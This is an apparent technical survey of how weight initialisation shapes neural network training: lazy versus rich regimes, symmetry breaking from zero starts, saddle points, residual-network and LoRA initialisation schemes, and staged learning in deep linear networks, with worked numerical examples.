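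With one input, both runs end at the same slope. The scale of the start affects the final function only when there are several ways to fit the data. Woodworth and colleagues considered d inputs, each with its own pair of weights:

f(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²)xᵢ

They proved that, if gradient flow fits the data exactly, it finds the solution that minimises a specific function of the coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². As α becomes large, this amounts to minimising the sum of squares, Σβᵢ². As α approaches zero, it amounts to minimising the sum of absolute values, Σ|βᵢ|, which favours sparse solutions, in which many coefficients are zero.

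Suppose the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 2. Any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fit it. By their formula, an initial scale of α = 10 gives coefficients of about (0.40, 0.80), α = 0.1 gives (0.10, 0.95), and α = 0.01 gives (0.01, 0.995). When α is large, the weights hardly change, and each coefficient grows in proportion to its input. When α is small, the weights grow roughly exponentially, so the coefficient on the larger input becomes much larger than the other before the error reaches zero.

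This preference can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If only r of the d inputs matter, the sparse solution needs on the order of r·log d examples, whereas the large-α solution needs on the order of d. But α may have to be extremely small to get close to the sparse solution. If the inputs in the example were 0.9 and 1, with a target of 1, the sparse solution would be (0, 1). At α = 0.1, the first coefficient would still be about two thirds of the second, and reducing it to 1% of the second would take an α of about 10⁻¹⁰. Woodworth and colleagues proved that two-layer models of this kind can need an exponentially small α to get close to the sparse limit. For three or more layers, a polynomially small α is enough.

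Smaller initial weights also make training slower. In this model, zero weights are a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Weights that start closer to this point take longer to move away from it. Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggested using the largest initial scale that still generalises well.

Their experiments with ordinary networks fit this advice. They trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on the MNIST handwritten digits, multiplying the He initial weights by different factors. Every network fitted the training set perfectly. The test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more, close to the 2.7% they got by training only the output layer. The unscaled He weights put the network just outside the lazy regime. The theorems do not apply to these networks, which are not diagonal linear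 models, but the effect of scale is in the same direction.

Chizat and colleagues found a larger gap on the photographs of CIFAR-10. A widened version of VGG-11, a standard image network, reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when its output was multiplied by ten million to make it lazy. The lazy network reached only 61.0% on its training data. They attributed this poor fit to bad conditioning, meaning that some patterns take far longer to learn than others. Part of the gap therefore comes from optimisation, so the gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by keeping the features fixed. They also cite a linearised network, built to avoid bad conditioning, that reached 77.4%.

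### How small is small?

A weight of 0.03 may be small or large for the purpose of laziness, depending on how many units share the work. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, mapped this dependence for networks of the form

f(x) = s · Σⱼ aⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x)

The m outgoing weights aⱼ start with typical size ε_a, the incoming weights with typical size ε_w, and s is a fixed output factor. If all the units' contributions had the same sign, the output would be roughly

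C = m·s·ε_a·ε_w

At the start the signs are random, so the actual output is smaller by a factor of about √m. If C is much larger than the targets, the network can fit them by shifting its units slightly, so that fewer contributions cancel. If C is much smaller, the weights have to grow.

With s = 1, inputs of length 1 and all weights around 0.03, C is 0.09 for 100 units and 90 for 100,000 units. The narrow network must enlarge its weights to produce an output of 1, while the wide one hardly needs to change them. Yet the wide network's output starts at only about 0.3, so a modest starting output does not show that a network is in the rich regime. With tanh units instead of ReLU, pre-activations would be about 0.03 and both networks would be almost linear in the inputs, but by this estimate only the wide one would also be almost linear in the weights.

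A second way to reach the lazy regime is to start the outgoing weights much smaller than the incoming ones. The outgoing weights can then grow to fit the data on their own while the incoming weights barely move. Because the output is exactly linear in the outgoing weights, the linear approximation stays accurate even when they change a lot. This works when m·s·ε_w² is large.

Luo and colleagues proved that, as the width grows, the relative change in the incoming weights goes to zero if either C or m·s·ε_w² grows as a power of m, and goes to infinity if both shrink as a power of m. In their experiments, the second case produced condensation, in which the weight vectors of many hidden units group along a few directions. At the critical boundary between the two cases, the weights change by an amount comparable to their starting size.

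| Starting rule | ε_a | ε_w | s | C as the width m grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | √(1/m) | √(1/p) | 1 | grows like √m: lazy |
| He | √(2/m) | √(2/p) | 1 | grows like √m: lazy |
| Glorot | √(2/(m + 1)) | √(2/(m + p)) | 1 | approaches 2: boundary |
| Jacot and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1/√m | grows like √m: lazy |
| Mean-field | 1 | 1 | 1/m | stays at 1: boundary |

Here p is the number of inputs. The mean-field scaling makes the output a plain average over the units, so the output changes by an amount of order one only if typical weights also change by an amount of order one. The Glorot rule is on the same boundary because it shrinks the incoming weights as the hidden layer widens.

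The boundary is sharp only in the limit of infinite width. Luo and colleagues tested it on a problem with four data points, using 1,000 to 40,000 hidden units, and estimated how the relative change in the weights grew or shrank with width. The trend reversed close to the predicted line, and experiments on MNIST gave a similar map. In a two-layer linear model with k hidden units and starting weights of size α, Woodworth and colleagues saw a comparable switch at about α²k = 1. The table describes how networks behave as their width increases, so it cannot by itself classify a particular network with 1,000 units.

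### Balance between the layers

Two networks can start with the same function and the same number of units and still train in different regimes. An example is f(x) = awx with one input and a target slope of 1. Its tangent kernel is (a² + w²)xx′, and gradient flow conserves a² − w². If the weights start at a = w = 0.1, they end at a = w = 1, and the kernel grows a hundredfold. If they start at a = 10 and w = 0.001, the initial slope is also 0.01, but w rises only to about 0.1 while a stays close to 10, so the kernel changes by about 0.02%.

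Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the version of this model with many inputs exactly, where w is a vector. The conserved quantity is

δ = η_w·a² − η_a·‖w‖²

where η_w and η_a are the learning rates of the two layers. Since δ contains both the weights and the learning rates, changing the learning rate of one layer can shift the balance just as rescaling its weights can. The sign of δ determines which layer learns faster.

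A balanced start has δ = 0. If the weights are also very small, w first turns towards the target direction while the output stays near zero, and then both layers grow. The kernel changes in both direction and size, so training is in the rich regime.

When δ is far above zero, which Kunin and colleagues call an upstream start, the outgoing weight is large and the earlier layer learns faster. The term a² dominates the kernel and hardly changes, so the linear model is lazy, as in the example with a = 10.

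In a downstream start, δ is far below zero, w is large, and the output layer learns faster. The outgoing weight quickly reaches the value that gives the best fit for the current direction of w. If that direction is wrong, w then turns slowly towards the right one, and the kernel changes late in training. An experimenter who stopped early would see only the lazy phase.

Wider linear networks follow a similar pattern, though it also depends on the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as both the input and the output, strong imbalance in either direction makes training lazy. Kunin and colleagues concluded that linear networks learn features quickly only from a balanced start. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) also gives an exact treatment of learning dynamics in deep linear networks.

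ReLU networks behave differently from linear ones when the earlier layer learns faster. If a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of 10 and an incoming weight vector of length 0.001, moving the incoming vector by 0.01 can point it in almost any direction, even though the movement is tiny compared with the outgoing weight. That direction determines which inputs activate the unit and therefore where the function has its corners. Turning the vector barely affects the kernel of a linear network, where every unit responds to every input, but in a ReLU network it changes which examples share active units, and therefore the kernel. An upstream initialization with a small overall scale can produce new features faster than a balanced one, even though the weights move only a short distance overall.

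A downstream start keeps the directions of the ReLU units almost fixed, and training is lazy if there are enough units to fit the data. This is the second route in Luo and colleagues' phase diagram, where training fits the data by changing the small outgoing weights. With too few units, the directions eventually start to turn, and training enters a delayed rich phase.

Kunin and colleagues tested these predictions by training a wide ReLU network to imitate a narrow one with 100 inputs. Small upstream starts gave the lowest test error of those they compared. They also report that upstream starts reduced the data needed to learn a hierarchical task and shortened the time to grokking, a late jump in test accuracy, in modular arithmetic. Their exact theory covers small models, and their evidence for deep networks is experimental. But the two-weight example shows that neither the initialisation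 scale nor the starting function is enough to tell whether training will be lazy or rich.

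## Why training cannot start from exactly zero

According to the textbook, weights of exactly zero are useless as a starting point because the derivatives vanish and the hidden units are all identical. Either problem can occur without the other. A one-hidden-layer tanh network with every weight at 0.5 has nonzero derivatives but identical units. A network with two hidden layers, random weights in its first layer and zeros in the other two has distinct first-layer units, but the derivatives for their weights are zero.

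### Vanishing derivatives

Let r = y − f(x) be the error of a one-hidden-layer network on one example. The derivative of the squared loss is −2r·σ(zⱼ) with respect to an outgoing weight aⱼ and −2r·aⱼ·σ′(zⱼ)·xₗ with respect to an incoming weight wⱼₗ. For the biases, it is −2r with respect to the output bias c and −2r·aⱼ·σ′(zⱼ) with respect to a hidden bias bⱼ.

If every weight and bias is zero, every pre-activation is zero too. Tanh, ReLU and GELU all output zero there, so the derivative of the loss with respect to aⱼ is zero. The derivatives for bⱼ and wⱼₗ contain the factor aⱼ, so they are zero as well. Only the output bias c can change. Changing c alters the error r but none of the other factors, so the other derivatives stay zero at every later step. The network ends up predicting the average target for every input.

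Extra layers do not help, because every weight's derivative is still zero. The derivative is the activation entering the weight multiplied by a backward signal that has passed through all the layers above. From the second layer upwards, the entering activation is zero. The first layer receives the input, but its backward signal is zero because it has passed through zero weights. Random batches, momentum and Adam (a common optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient) make no difference, because the derivatives are zero on every example.

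### Identical units

Suppose two hidden units j and k start with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight. Their pre-activations agree on every input, so every factor in the formulas above agrees too. Both units therefore receive the same update and are still equal after it. The argument applies again at the next step, and so at every step. If all m units start out equal, the network always computes

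c + m·a·σ(b + w·x)

Together, m identical hidden units act as a single hidden unit with an outgoing weight m times as large. A thousand tanh units that start as copies can therefore fit only one S-curve.

The argument works for any activation and any shared starting value. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) proved it under gradient flow in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, for a general kind of layer whose "units" can also be convolutional kernels or transformer attention heads. They also proved that a single unit whose weights are all zero stays that way if its activation is zero at that point, even while the other units train. Both results are part of a wider theory of networks that behave like narrower ones.

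Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) point out in *Beyond Signal Propagation* that hidden units with the same incoming weights should still drift apart during training if their outgoing weights differ. They tested this in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on the MNIST digits, starting with several copies of each hidden unit. Test error rose as the number of initially distinct units fell, so back-propagation did not fully separate the copies. Adding a little independent noise to each copy's starting weights largely removed the problem.

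### Two steps by hand

A network with one input, two hidden units and no hidden biases is small enough to train by hand. Let the only training example be x = 1 with target y = 1, and let the step size be 0.1. Each step then changes c by 0.2r, each aⱼ by 0.2r·σ(wⱼ), and each wⱼ by 0.2r·aⱼ·σ′(wⱼ).

| Activation | After step | c | a₁ and a₂ | w₁ and w₂ | Output f(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
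| tanh | 2 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Logistic | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Logistic | 2 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.0035 | 0.51 |

When a tanh network starts from exactly zero, only the output bias changes. A logistic unit outputs ½ at zero, so its outgoing weight aⱼ has a nonzero derivative and changes at the first step. Once aⱼ is nonzero, the incoming weight has a derivative of 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0035 at the second step. In a logistic network with several hidden layers, the weights start to change one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input.

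The textbook's "never moves" claim is therefore too strong for this logistic network. The other objection still applies. The two units remain exact copies, so the network can become nonlinear, but its output can only take the shape of a single S-curve.

Logistic networks can also be completely stuck. With several training examples, the first derivatives for c and for every aⱼ are proportional to the sum of the targets. If the targets have a mean of zero, as standardised targets do, this sum is zero and gradient descent on the full training set doesn't move. Random batches would get training moving, because their targets rarely sum to exactly zero.

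### The origin is a saddle

A point with zero gradient could be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. The smallest example that settles the question has two weights in a chain and the loss

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2

Both first derivatives, (ab − 1)b and (ab − 1)a, vanish at the origin. The second derivative with respect to a alone is b², the one with respect to b alone is a², and the mixed one is 2ab − 1. At the origin, only the mixed derivative is nonzero, with the value −1. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, therefore has the eigenvalues −1 and +1. Moving along a = b = t gives

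L = ½ − t² + t⁴/2

so the loss falls. Moving along a = −b = t gives ½ + t² + t⁴/2, so it rises. The origin is a saddle, and any small push with a component along a = b will grow.

With a third weight, the loss is (abc − 1)²/2 = ½ − abc + (abc)²/2. It has no second-order terms, so every second derivative is zero at the origin. The loss still falls along a = b = c = t for small positive t, where it equals ½ − t³ + t⁶/2, but it is much flatter than with two weights. At t = 0.1, the two-weight loss has fallen by about 0.01 and the three-weight loss by about 0.001. With L weights, the loss falls by about tᴸ, which is why small nonzero weights in a deep network can stay near zero for so long.

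A saddle is strict if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, meaning that the surface curves downward in some direction. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) proves that every saddle is strict in linear networks with one hidden layer, and that deeper linear networks have non-strict saddles. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the origin is a non-strict saddle whenever there are at least three layers of weights and the zero function is not a local minimum of the loss. Standard convergence proofs for non-convex problems require all saddles to be strict, so they do not cover these networks.

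*Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (2024) classifies saddles by order. At a first-order saddle, the second derivatives show a descent direction. At a second-order saddle, the second derivatives are all zero, and the descent direction appears only in the third derivatives. For a linear network, the order of the saddle at the origin equals the number of hidden layers.

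The flatness at the origin depends on the training objective as well as the network. In predictive coding, an alternative to backpropagation, the hidden activities settle into equilibrium before the weights change. *Only Strict Saddles* proved that the resulting objective has a strict saddle there for linear networks of any depth, and *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) also presents this result.

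How flat the loss is also depends on how many weights in the chain are zero. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, analyzes this for the loss (w₁w₂⋯w_L − s)²/2, where s is a nonzero target. The derivative for one weight contains the product of all the others, and the mixed second derivative for two weights contains the product of the remaining weights. The following table shows the results.

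| Zero weights in the chain | First derivatives | Second derivatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nonzero for the zero weight | Not needed | Training starts at the first step |
| Two | All zero | One downward and one upward direction | Strict saddle |
| Three or more | All zero | All zero | Non-strict saddle |

For example, a chain with weights 0, 0, 2 and 3 and target 1 is at a strict saddle, with Hessian eigenvalues of −6 and +6, even though it has four layers.

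Smooth nonlinear networks behave like linear ones near the origin, but the origin can be flat to second order even with a single hidden layer. In a tanh network with one hidden layer, the second-order term that couples the output weight aⱼ to the input weights wⱼ is proportional to the sum of rᵢxᵢ over the training examples, where rᵢ is the error on example i and xᵢ is its input. This term vanishes if the errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, as they are when the target is x², the inputs lie symmetrically around zero, and the output bias has fitted the mean.

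### Biases and the output layer

A network can start with many weights at zero and still train, as long as the zeros do not make every derivative zero and the units differ in some way.

Biases can start at zero. They are added rather than multiplied, so setting them to zero doesn't remove a factor from any derivative, and the random weights keep the units different from one another.

Training can also start with only the output layer at zero. Suppose the two tanh units from the worked example have incoming weights of 0.5 and −1, and outgoing weights of zero. The network's initial output is exactly zero, but its hidden units already compute different functions. After one step, the outgoing weights are 0.2 × tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.092 and 0.2 × tanh(−1) ≈ −0.152. The incoming weights start to move at the second step, in opposite directions.

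Whether the reverse arrangement, with zero incoming weights and random outgoing ones, works depends on the activation. It works for tanh, which has a slope of 1 at zero. It usually fails for ReLU, because common software sets the slope at zero to 0. If the hidden biases are also zero, σ(zⱼ) and σ′(zⱼ) are both zero, so neither layer's weights can change.

### The last layer of a residual branch

A residual block outputs h + F(h), where h is its input and F is the branch that the shortcut bypasses. With ordinary starting weights, the branch output has about the same variance as h, so each block roughly doubles the variance. Fifty blocks would multiply it by about 10¹⁵. Normalisation layers usually prevent this.

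Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, removed those layers and instead set the last layer of every branch to zero. Each block then passes its input on unchanged at first. They modelled a branch with m layers as a product of scalars:

F(x) = a₁a₂⋯aₘx

If only aₘ is zero, the derivative with respect to aₘ contains the factor a₁⋯aₘ₋₁x, which is not zero, so the last layer changes first and the earlier layers follow. The earlier layers start with random weights, so the features that the last layer combines are already distinct.

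Fixup also sets the final classification layer to zero. In a plain chain, two zero layers would create a saddle, but here the shortcuts carry the signal around the branches, so the classification layer receives a nonzero input and its weights change at the first step. The weights in the last layer of each branch can change at the second step, and those in the rest of the branch at the third.

In Fixup, rescaling the other weights in each branch matters more than the zeros. The method multiplies these weights by L^(−1/(2m−2)), where L is now the number of branches and m is the number of layers in each. With 100 branches of two layers, the factor is 0.1. A training step then changes each branch's output by about a hundredth of the step size, and the 100 changes add up to about one full step. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma found that this rescaling was necessary and sufficient for training extremely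 deep networks, and that the zeros and some added biases and multipliers improved results further. On CIFAR-10, a Fixup network with 10,000 layers matched batch normalisation, the usual normalisation layer in image networks, after one pass through the data. The test was limited to one pass because training such deep networks takes so much computation.

*ReZero is All You Need* (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method, ReZero, in which only one parameter per residual branch starts at zero. Each layer computes h + αF(h), where F has ordinary random weights and α is a trainable scalar initialized to zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to α contains F(h) and is generally nonzero, so α can change at the first step. The weights inside F can change only after that, because their derivatives contain α as a factor.

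"ReZero is All You Need" uses a toy model with one unit per layer, a weight w shared by all layers, and a factor α that scales each layer's contribution. After L layers, the output is (1 + αw)ᴸx, where x is the input. With α = w = 1 and 100 layers, the output is 2¹⁰⁰ times the input, and raising w by 1% raises the output by about 65%, so gradient descent would need an extremely small step size. With α = 0, the output equals the input, and the first step changes only α.

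Bachlechner and colleagues compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same training settings. One was "zero γ", which sets the scale of a normalisation layer in each branch to zero.

| Method | Error, 56 layers | Error, 110 layers | Passes to reach 80% accuracy, 110 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard residual network | 6.27% | 6.24% | 23 |
| Zero γ | 7.84% | 7.49% | 36 |
| Fixup | 7.26% | 7.10% | 15 |
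| ReZero | 6.58% | 5.93% | 14 |

ReZero and Fixup learned faster than the standard network, but starting from zero did not reliably reduce the final error. ReZero's advantage at 110 layers is about the size of the statistical uncertainty. Fixup was at a disadvantage because it removes batch normalisation, which helps reduce overfitting, while ReZero kept it in this comparison.

### One of the two LoRA matrices

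Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a large pretrained model cheaply. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W + s·BA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a matrix s·BA to a pretrained weight matrix, where s is a fixed scale. The product BA has rank at most r, the number of rows of A, which is usually small. If G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the whole matrix, the derivative for B is s·GAᵀ and the derivative for A is s·BᵀG. Setting B to zero and A to random values makes BA zero, so training starts from exactly the pretrained model. B can change at the first step because A is nonzero, and A can change at the second, once B is nonzero. The random rows of A also differ from one another, so the r components do not stay identical.

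Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) note in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* that training stays stuck at a saddle if both LoRA matrices, A and B, start at zero. They also compared setting only A or only B to zero. Both choices start from the same function, but zero B with random A performed better on average in experiments with language models. Their analysis of very wide models suggests that this choice allows larger learning rates before the output becomes unstable.

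*Beyond Zero Initialization* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that starting both matrices, A and B, at nonzero random values made fine-tuning less sensitive to a learning rate that was too small, and usually more accurate. If B starts at zero, its size is roughly proportional to the learning rate, and so is each change in A. The effect of training A on the output is then proportional to the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts this effect to a quarter. If B starts at a suitable nonzero size, halving the rate only halves the effect. The random product BA slightly disturbs the pretrained model, but this did not reduce the final accuracy over a broad range of starting sizes.

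Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HRP*, identify a different drawback, that the random matrix determines the directions in which training starts. They analysed how well an adapter can approximate a target matrix when the random matrix stays fixed and only the matrix that starts at zero is trained. Suppose the target has rank one and 1,000 input dimensions, and the adapter has rank 8. The adapter's rank is high enough to fit this target perfectly, but by their formula training removes only 0.8% of the initial loss on average, because eight random directions capture little of the target's single input direction.

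Standard LoRA trains both matrices and can correct the directions. Chen and colleagues proved that it stays close to the fixed version early in training, but their bound loosens as training continues, so the bound doesn't show that long runs end equally badly. They propose training a higher-rank adapter for a few steps and starting from its main directions. They report that this outperformed other starting methods on several language tasks.

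*GoRA* (2025) lists several other nonzero starts, based on the pretrained weights, activations or gradients. These make BA nonzero, so the initial product has to be subtracted from W to preserve the pretrained function, which complicates later use of the model. *BaLoRA* (2026) still describes a random A and a zero B as the usual choice.

### Is randomness necessary?

Blumenfeld and colleagues tested whether units need to start out different, using ConstNet, a residual network in which almost all the weights start at zero and all the features in a layer start out identical. Its shortcuts keep the signal and the gradients from vanishing, so the only remaining problem is the symmetry between features. On CIFAR-10, ConstNet's results varied widely depending on small sources of noise.

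| Start | Source of noise during training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random (He rule) | Ordinary | 95.40% |
| Mostly zero | Rounding differences on the graphics processor | 95.37% |
| Mostly zero | Random removal of 1% of activations | 95.46% |
| Mostly zero | None | 24.79% |

The rounding differences arise because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits of the sum. These differences were enough to separate the units. They would not help a plain tanh network that starts entirely at zero, because a product with a factor of exactly zero is zero regardless of the order of addition.

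Depending on the hardware, some runs that relied on rounding alone stayed at chance accuracy for many passes before they began to learn. The noise also has to spread through the network. In a second design with 13 adjustable layers, Blumenfeld and colleagues replaced layers that passed each feature on separately with layers that averaged them. Accuracy fell from 94% with no averaging layers to 88% with five, 45% with seven and 30% with all 13.

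ConstNet still relied on noise during training. *ZerO Initialization* (Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2021) removed randomness from the starting weights without making the units identical. Where two layers have the same width, ZerO uses the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each unit starts by passing on a different coordinate of the signal. In residual networks, ZerO also sets the last layer of each branch to zero, as Fixup does.

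Layers that are wider than their input need more care. If an identity matrix padded with zeros feeds 784 inputs into 2,048 hidden units, the other 1,264 units output zero for every input, so the zero-unit problem returns in that part of the layer. Zhao and colleagues proved that these units never become useful in a ReLU network. However wide the hidden layers are, the changes training makes to each square weight matrix between them have rank at most 784.

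ZerO sets initial weights with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 before rescaling. The smallest nontrivial one has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The matrix sends every input to all the hidden units, with different patterns of sign, so every unit receives a signal. ReLU can then produce more independent features than there are inputs. In an MNIST experiment, the rank rose above 784, the number of inputs, as predicted.

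ZerO reached practically the same final accuracy as random initial weights. An 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 had an average error of 5.13% with ZerO and 5.15% with the He rule, over ten runs each. A 50-layer network on ImageNet had errors of 23.43% and 23.46%, respectively. In the ZerO paper's rerun of ConstNet, the error was 72.39% without noise and 5.41% with rounding noise, which agrees with the earlier result.

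Random starting weights are therefore not necessary for these image networks, although the order of the training batches was still random. ZerO also needed the learning rate to increase gradually at the start, because most of its initial weights are exactly zero. The evidence for transformers is weaker. On a small language dataset, ZerO performed about as well as the standard initialization with up to eight layers, and it still trained with 10 and 20 layers, where the standard initialization failed. But these transformers were smaller than usual for the task and predicted text poorly, so the test provides little evidence about large language models.

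## Staged learning in deep linear networks

Small nonzero weights eventually grow away from the saddle at the origin. The order in which a network then learns is easiest to calculate for a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no activation functions:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x

The function computed by a deep linear network stays linear in the inputs throughout training. It is not linear in the weights, because they multiply one another, and the loss can plateau for long periods and then drop suddenly. The equations that describe this training also approximately describe a smooth nonlinear network, such as one with tanh units, while its pre-activations are small.

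### Two modes in a two-layer network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of two layers of weights for specially chosen starting weights. A small example shows how the solution works. Take two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with targets y₁ = 3x₁ and y₂ = x₂. Hidden unit j connects only input j to output j, with incoming weight wⱼ and outgoing weight aⱼ, and all other connections start at zero. The inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have the same mean square. The other connections then stay at zero, and the loss, suitably scaled, splits into two separate terms:

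½(3 − a₁w₁)² + ½(1 − a₂w₂)²

For a term with target strength s, gradient flow gives

dw/dt = a(s − aw)

da/dt = w(s − aw)

Since gradient flow conserves a² − w², a balanced start (a = w) stays balanced. Their product u = aw then follows the logistic equation, familiar from population growth:

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is small, it grows like e^(2st). As it approaches s, the remaining error shrinks at the same exponential rate. The full solution is an S-shaped curve,

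u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting value. The curve reaches half of its final height at time

t = (1/2s)·ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

The table applies these formulas to the two strengths in the example.

| u₀ | Starting weights | Half-strength time, s = 3 | Half-strength time, s = 1 | Progress of s = 1 when s = 3 reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 0.6% |
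| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 42% |

From the smaller start, the loss falls from 5 to about 0.5, stays near that level for a while, and then falls to zero. From the larger start, the two curves overlap and there is no clear plateau. Making u₀ ten times smaller delays the stronger part by about 0.38 and the weaker one by about 1.15, which widens the gap between them. Each part's rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2/s, where s is its strength in the data. This time is about the same from any very small start, so the initialisation scale affects the delay before the rise but not its speed.

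A linear model with a single layer of weights has no such stages, because they come from multiplying weights across layers. The single-layer model's coefficients obey du/dt = s − u, so both start at zero and reach half their final values at time 0.69.

Any whitened data set splits into similar parts. The products yxᵀ, summed over the training examples, form a matrix that records how strongly each output varies with each input. Its singular value decomposition is

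s₁q₁v₁ᵀ + s₂q₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a singular mode, which links an input pattern vₖ to an output pattern qₖ with strength sₖ, its singular value. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the output patterns. If the starting weights are balanced and aligned, meaning that each mode uses its own direction in the hidden layer, every mode follows its own S-shaped curve. If there are fewer hidden units than modes, the network ends up with only the strongest modes, because every other resting point is unstable.

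### Random starting weights

Random starting weights are neither aligned nor balanced. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces exact solutions for multi-layer linear networks to Fukumizu's 1998 work, but notes that these solutions assumed balanced weights, which a random Gaussian start does not provide. From such a start, modes share hidden units and interfere with one another.

Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a linear network with 32 hidden units on 32 input patterns, starting from small random weights and a mode strength of about 10⁻⁶. The learning curves of this network and of a tanh network trained on the same data stayed reasonably close to the formula. The researchers warned that the agreement for tanh probably depends on the task and should not last once the network becomes strongly nonlinear.

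In the worked example, an input of size 1 gives the first hidden unit a pre-activation of √u. By time 0.77, u has grown from 0.0001 to 0.01 and the pre-activation is 0.1, where tanh is still almost linear. At half strength, the pre-activation is 1.2, and tanh is 31% below the line. The linear solution is therefore more accurate during the initial wait than during the rise that follows.

Small random weights become aligned during the wait. Near the origin, the part of the weights that lies along mode k grows like e^(sₖt), so the strongest mode soon dominates. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on saddle-to-saddle dynamics, proved that when this mode has grown from size ε to order one in a two-layer network, the rest of the weights are of order

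ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

With ε = 0.0001, this is about 0.002 for strengths of 3 and 1, but 0.7 for strengths of 3 and 2.9. Modes of nearly equal strength therefore hardly separate unless ε is extremely small.

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, worked out the timing of learning for whitened inputs. In their setting, one layer starts at zero and the other starts as a random matrix with orthogonal columns of length √(2ρ), where ρ is small. The weights first align with the modes, within a time that does not depend on ρ, while the loss hardly changes. The modes grow later, and after a time c·ln(1/ρ) the network has learned those stronger than 1/(2c), if it has enough hidden units.

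As the numbers of inputs, hidden units and modes grow together, the separate stages merge into a continuous process that runs from the strongest modes to the weakest. Martin and colleagues checked this in simulations with 500 inputs and a target with 275 modes. The loss curve can therefore be smooth even when the network learns the modes in strict order.

Classification accuracy can also change greatly while the loss stays nearly flat, because the predicted class depends only on which output is largest, however small the outputs are. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) found that accuracy can rise early, drop, and recover much later. The rise and much of the drop happen before the loss visibly changes. In a wide two-layer linear network, the modes first appear in roughly the same proportions as in the target, so the tiny outputs already rank the classes well. The strongest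 mode then outgrows the others, and may rank the classes less well on its own. Accuracy recovers when the remaining modes grow.

For one synthetic task, Gusev and colleagues proved that accuracy approaches 100%, falls to 0 and returns to 100%. They saw milder versions in ReLU networks on MNIST and in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. A linear model with one layer of weights showed no such drop on MNIST. Their proofs cover only linear networks, so the cause in the other networks is less certain.

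### Saddles of increasing rank

Between stages, the network sits near a new saddle. In the worked example, this saddle is at u₁ = 3 and u₂ = 0, and the loss falls again once the second mode grows. The rank of the network's overall matrix (the number of nonzero singular values) rises from 0 to 1 to 2. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied how small a wide network's random initial weights must be for it to learn in stages. They gave every weight the variance m^(−γ), where m is the width of the hidden layers, and found a threshold at γ = 1.

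| Exponent | Position of the start as m grows |
|---|---|
| γ < 1 | Close to a global minimum, far from any saddle |
| γ = 1 | At a distance of order one from both |
| γ > 1 | Close to a saddle, far from any global minimum |

Training is lazy below the threshold, while above it a wider network starts closer to a saddle. At γ = 2, a network that is a hundred times wider starts about ten times closer, so its plateaus are longer. The threshold is for networks whose initial weights have the same variance in every layer, so it doesn't apply directly to the LeCun rule, which uses larger weights in the first layer if the hidden layers are wider than the input.

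Jacot and colleagues then fixed the width and let the random initial weights shrink towards zero. They proved that training leaves the origin along a path on which every weight matrix has rank one, as if each hidden layer had a single unit, and then comes arbitrarily close to a rank-one critical point. This point is a saddle unless it fits the data as well as possible. The theorem needs neither whitened inputs nor balanced weights, but the largest singular value must be unique. The result holds with probability 1 for up to three layers of weights and at least ½ for more, because the proof does not rule out that a deeper network gets stuck. With initial weights of size ε, the time spent near the origin grows like ln(1/ε) for two layers and like ε^(−(L−2)) for L > 2 layers.

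The rest of the sequence is a conjecture, in which training passes saddles of rank 1, 2, 3 and so on until the network fits the data. In one experiment, a network with four layers of weights paused on three plateaus while fitting a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3. A proof of the later steps would have to show that the network doesn't approach the next saddle from a direction that hinders its escape. In deep networks, the later saddles also differ in shape from the origin, because the loss around them curves upwards in some directions.

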